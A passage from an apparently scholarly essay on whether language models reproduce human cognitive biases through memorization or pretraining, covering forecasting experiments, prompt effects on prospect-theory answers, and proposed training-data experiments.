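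Memorization could also explain both trends, because the researchers used the original questions. Discussions of belief questions such as the Linda problem usually say that the popular answer is wrong, while those of preferences, such as people's dislike of unknown odds, mostly describe what people choose. A model that had memorized this literature better might therefore give more rational answers to belief questions and more human-like answers to preference questions.

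One of the experiments is better protected from recall. The models saw a graph of a randomly generated series and forecast its next values. Each value followed the rule

*x*ₜ = ρ × *x*ₜ₋₁ + random noise

If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher. The smaller models did too, while the larger ones were close to correct when they forecast one step ahead. The larger models therefore can't have improved on belief questions only by remembering famous answers.

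The larger models still made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead. They also made it when they forecast one step ahead if the prompt gave more detail about the rule. But in the original study, the same detail made no difference to people. Two subjects that make the same error but respond differently to the same information are probably not using the same strategy.

Model sizes can be compared only roughly, because companies often don't publish them. Bini and colleagues class GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although it scores higher on the MMLU benchmark. All twelve models are now old, and the trend is based on only six preference questions.

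### Changing what the model has read

Model size, training data and later training usually change together. An experiment on training can change one of them and leave the rest alone.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped instruction data between models. Models with the same pretraining ended up with more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data, which suggests that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

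Marks and Vollberg offer weaker evidence of the same kind. Most of their models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when they saw one outcome at a time. A version of Llama 3.1 with no training after pretraining showed the same pattern in 62% of its simulated participants. Later training is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although this result comes from a single model that was given slightly different prompts.

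Neither result shows whether training on descriptions of the experiments contributed to it. Researchers could test this in other paradigms the way proposed for the Stroop task, by comparing models trained with and without such descriptions. The main difficulty would be removing every paraphrase from the training data.

Researchers could also add text to the training data. Yax and colleagues deliberately contaminated a model with test items, and the same method could work for a whole paradigm. Researchers would invent a bias that people don't have, such as giving lower estimates after reading a word in green, and add articles that report it as an established finding. If the trained model then showed the bias on new questions, training on reports of a result would be enough to produce it. A control model should be trained on equally long articles that report no effect.

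Bini and colleagues prompted twelve models to act as rational investors. In one condition, the prompt also included a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three prospect-theory questions, these additions reduced rational answers by about 29 percentage points and increased human-like ones by about 20, although the increase was only marginally significant.

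Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. But a four-step guide to rational choice, which also made the prompt longer, had a smaller effect that wasn't significant. The summary may instead have made the human answers more available, despite the warning. If so, describing a bias in the prompt can help to produce it.

### People learn strategies from culture too

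Even if these experiments showed that a model had learned its strategy from text, it might still share the human strategy, because people also learn many of their strategies from others. Someone who solves the bat-and-ball problem with algebra probably learned algebra at school, but they are still using it. Sometimes the human strategy is itself recall. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, and a model that remembers it too is doing much the same thing.

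A model may have learned a procedure, such as judging probability by how well a description fits, or only a result, such as the fact that most people choose the feminist bank teller. Only the procedure can be applied to someone the model has never read about. New items, changes in reliability and held-out predictions can help to distinguish the two cases, wherever the procedure came from.

This reply shows that a model that learned from text could still share the human strategy, but it is not evidence that any particular model does. It is also weaker when the explanation for the human behavior depends on human limitations. If people adjust too little from an anchor because adjusting takes effort, a model that learned the resulting pattern from their writing has the same bias without making any adjustment.

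Text is also an imperfect record of how people think. Marks and Vollberg point out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones, although bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. They suggest this may be why the models rated gains as more intense than losses, while people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. The difference usually shrank or disappeared when the models could compare several outcomes, whereas in people, comparing a gain with a loss tends to make the loss weigh more.
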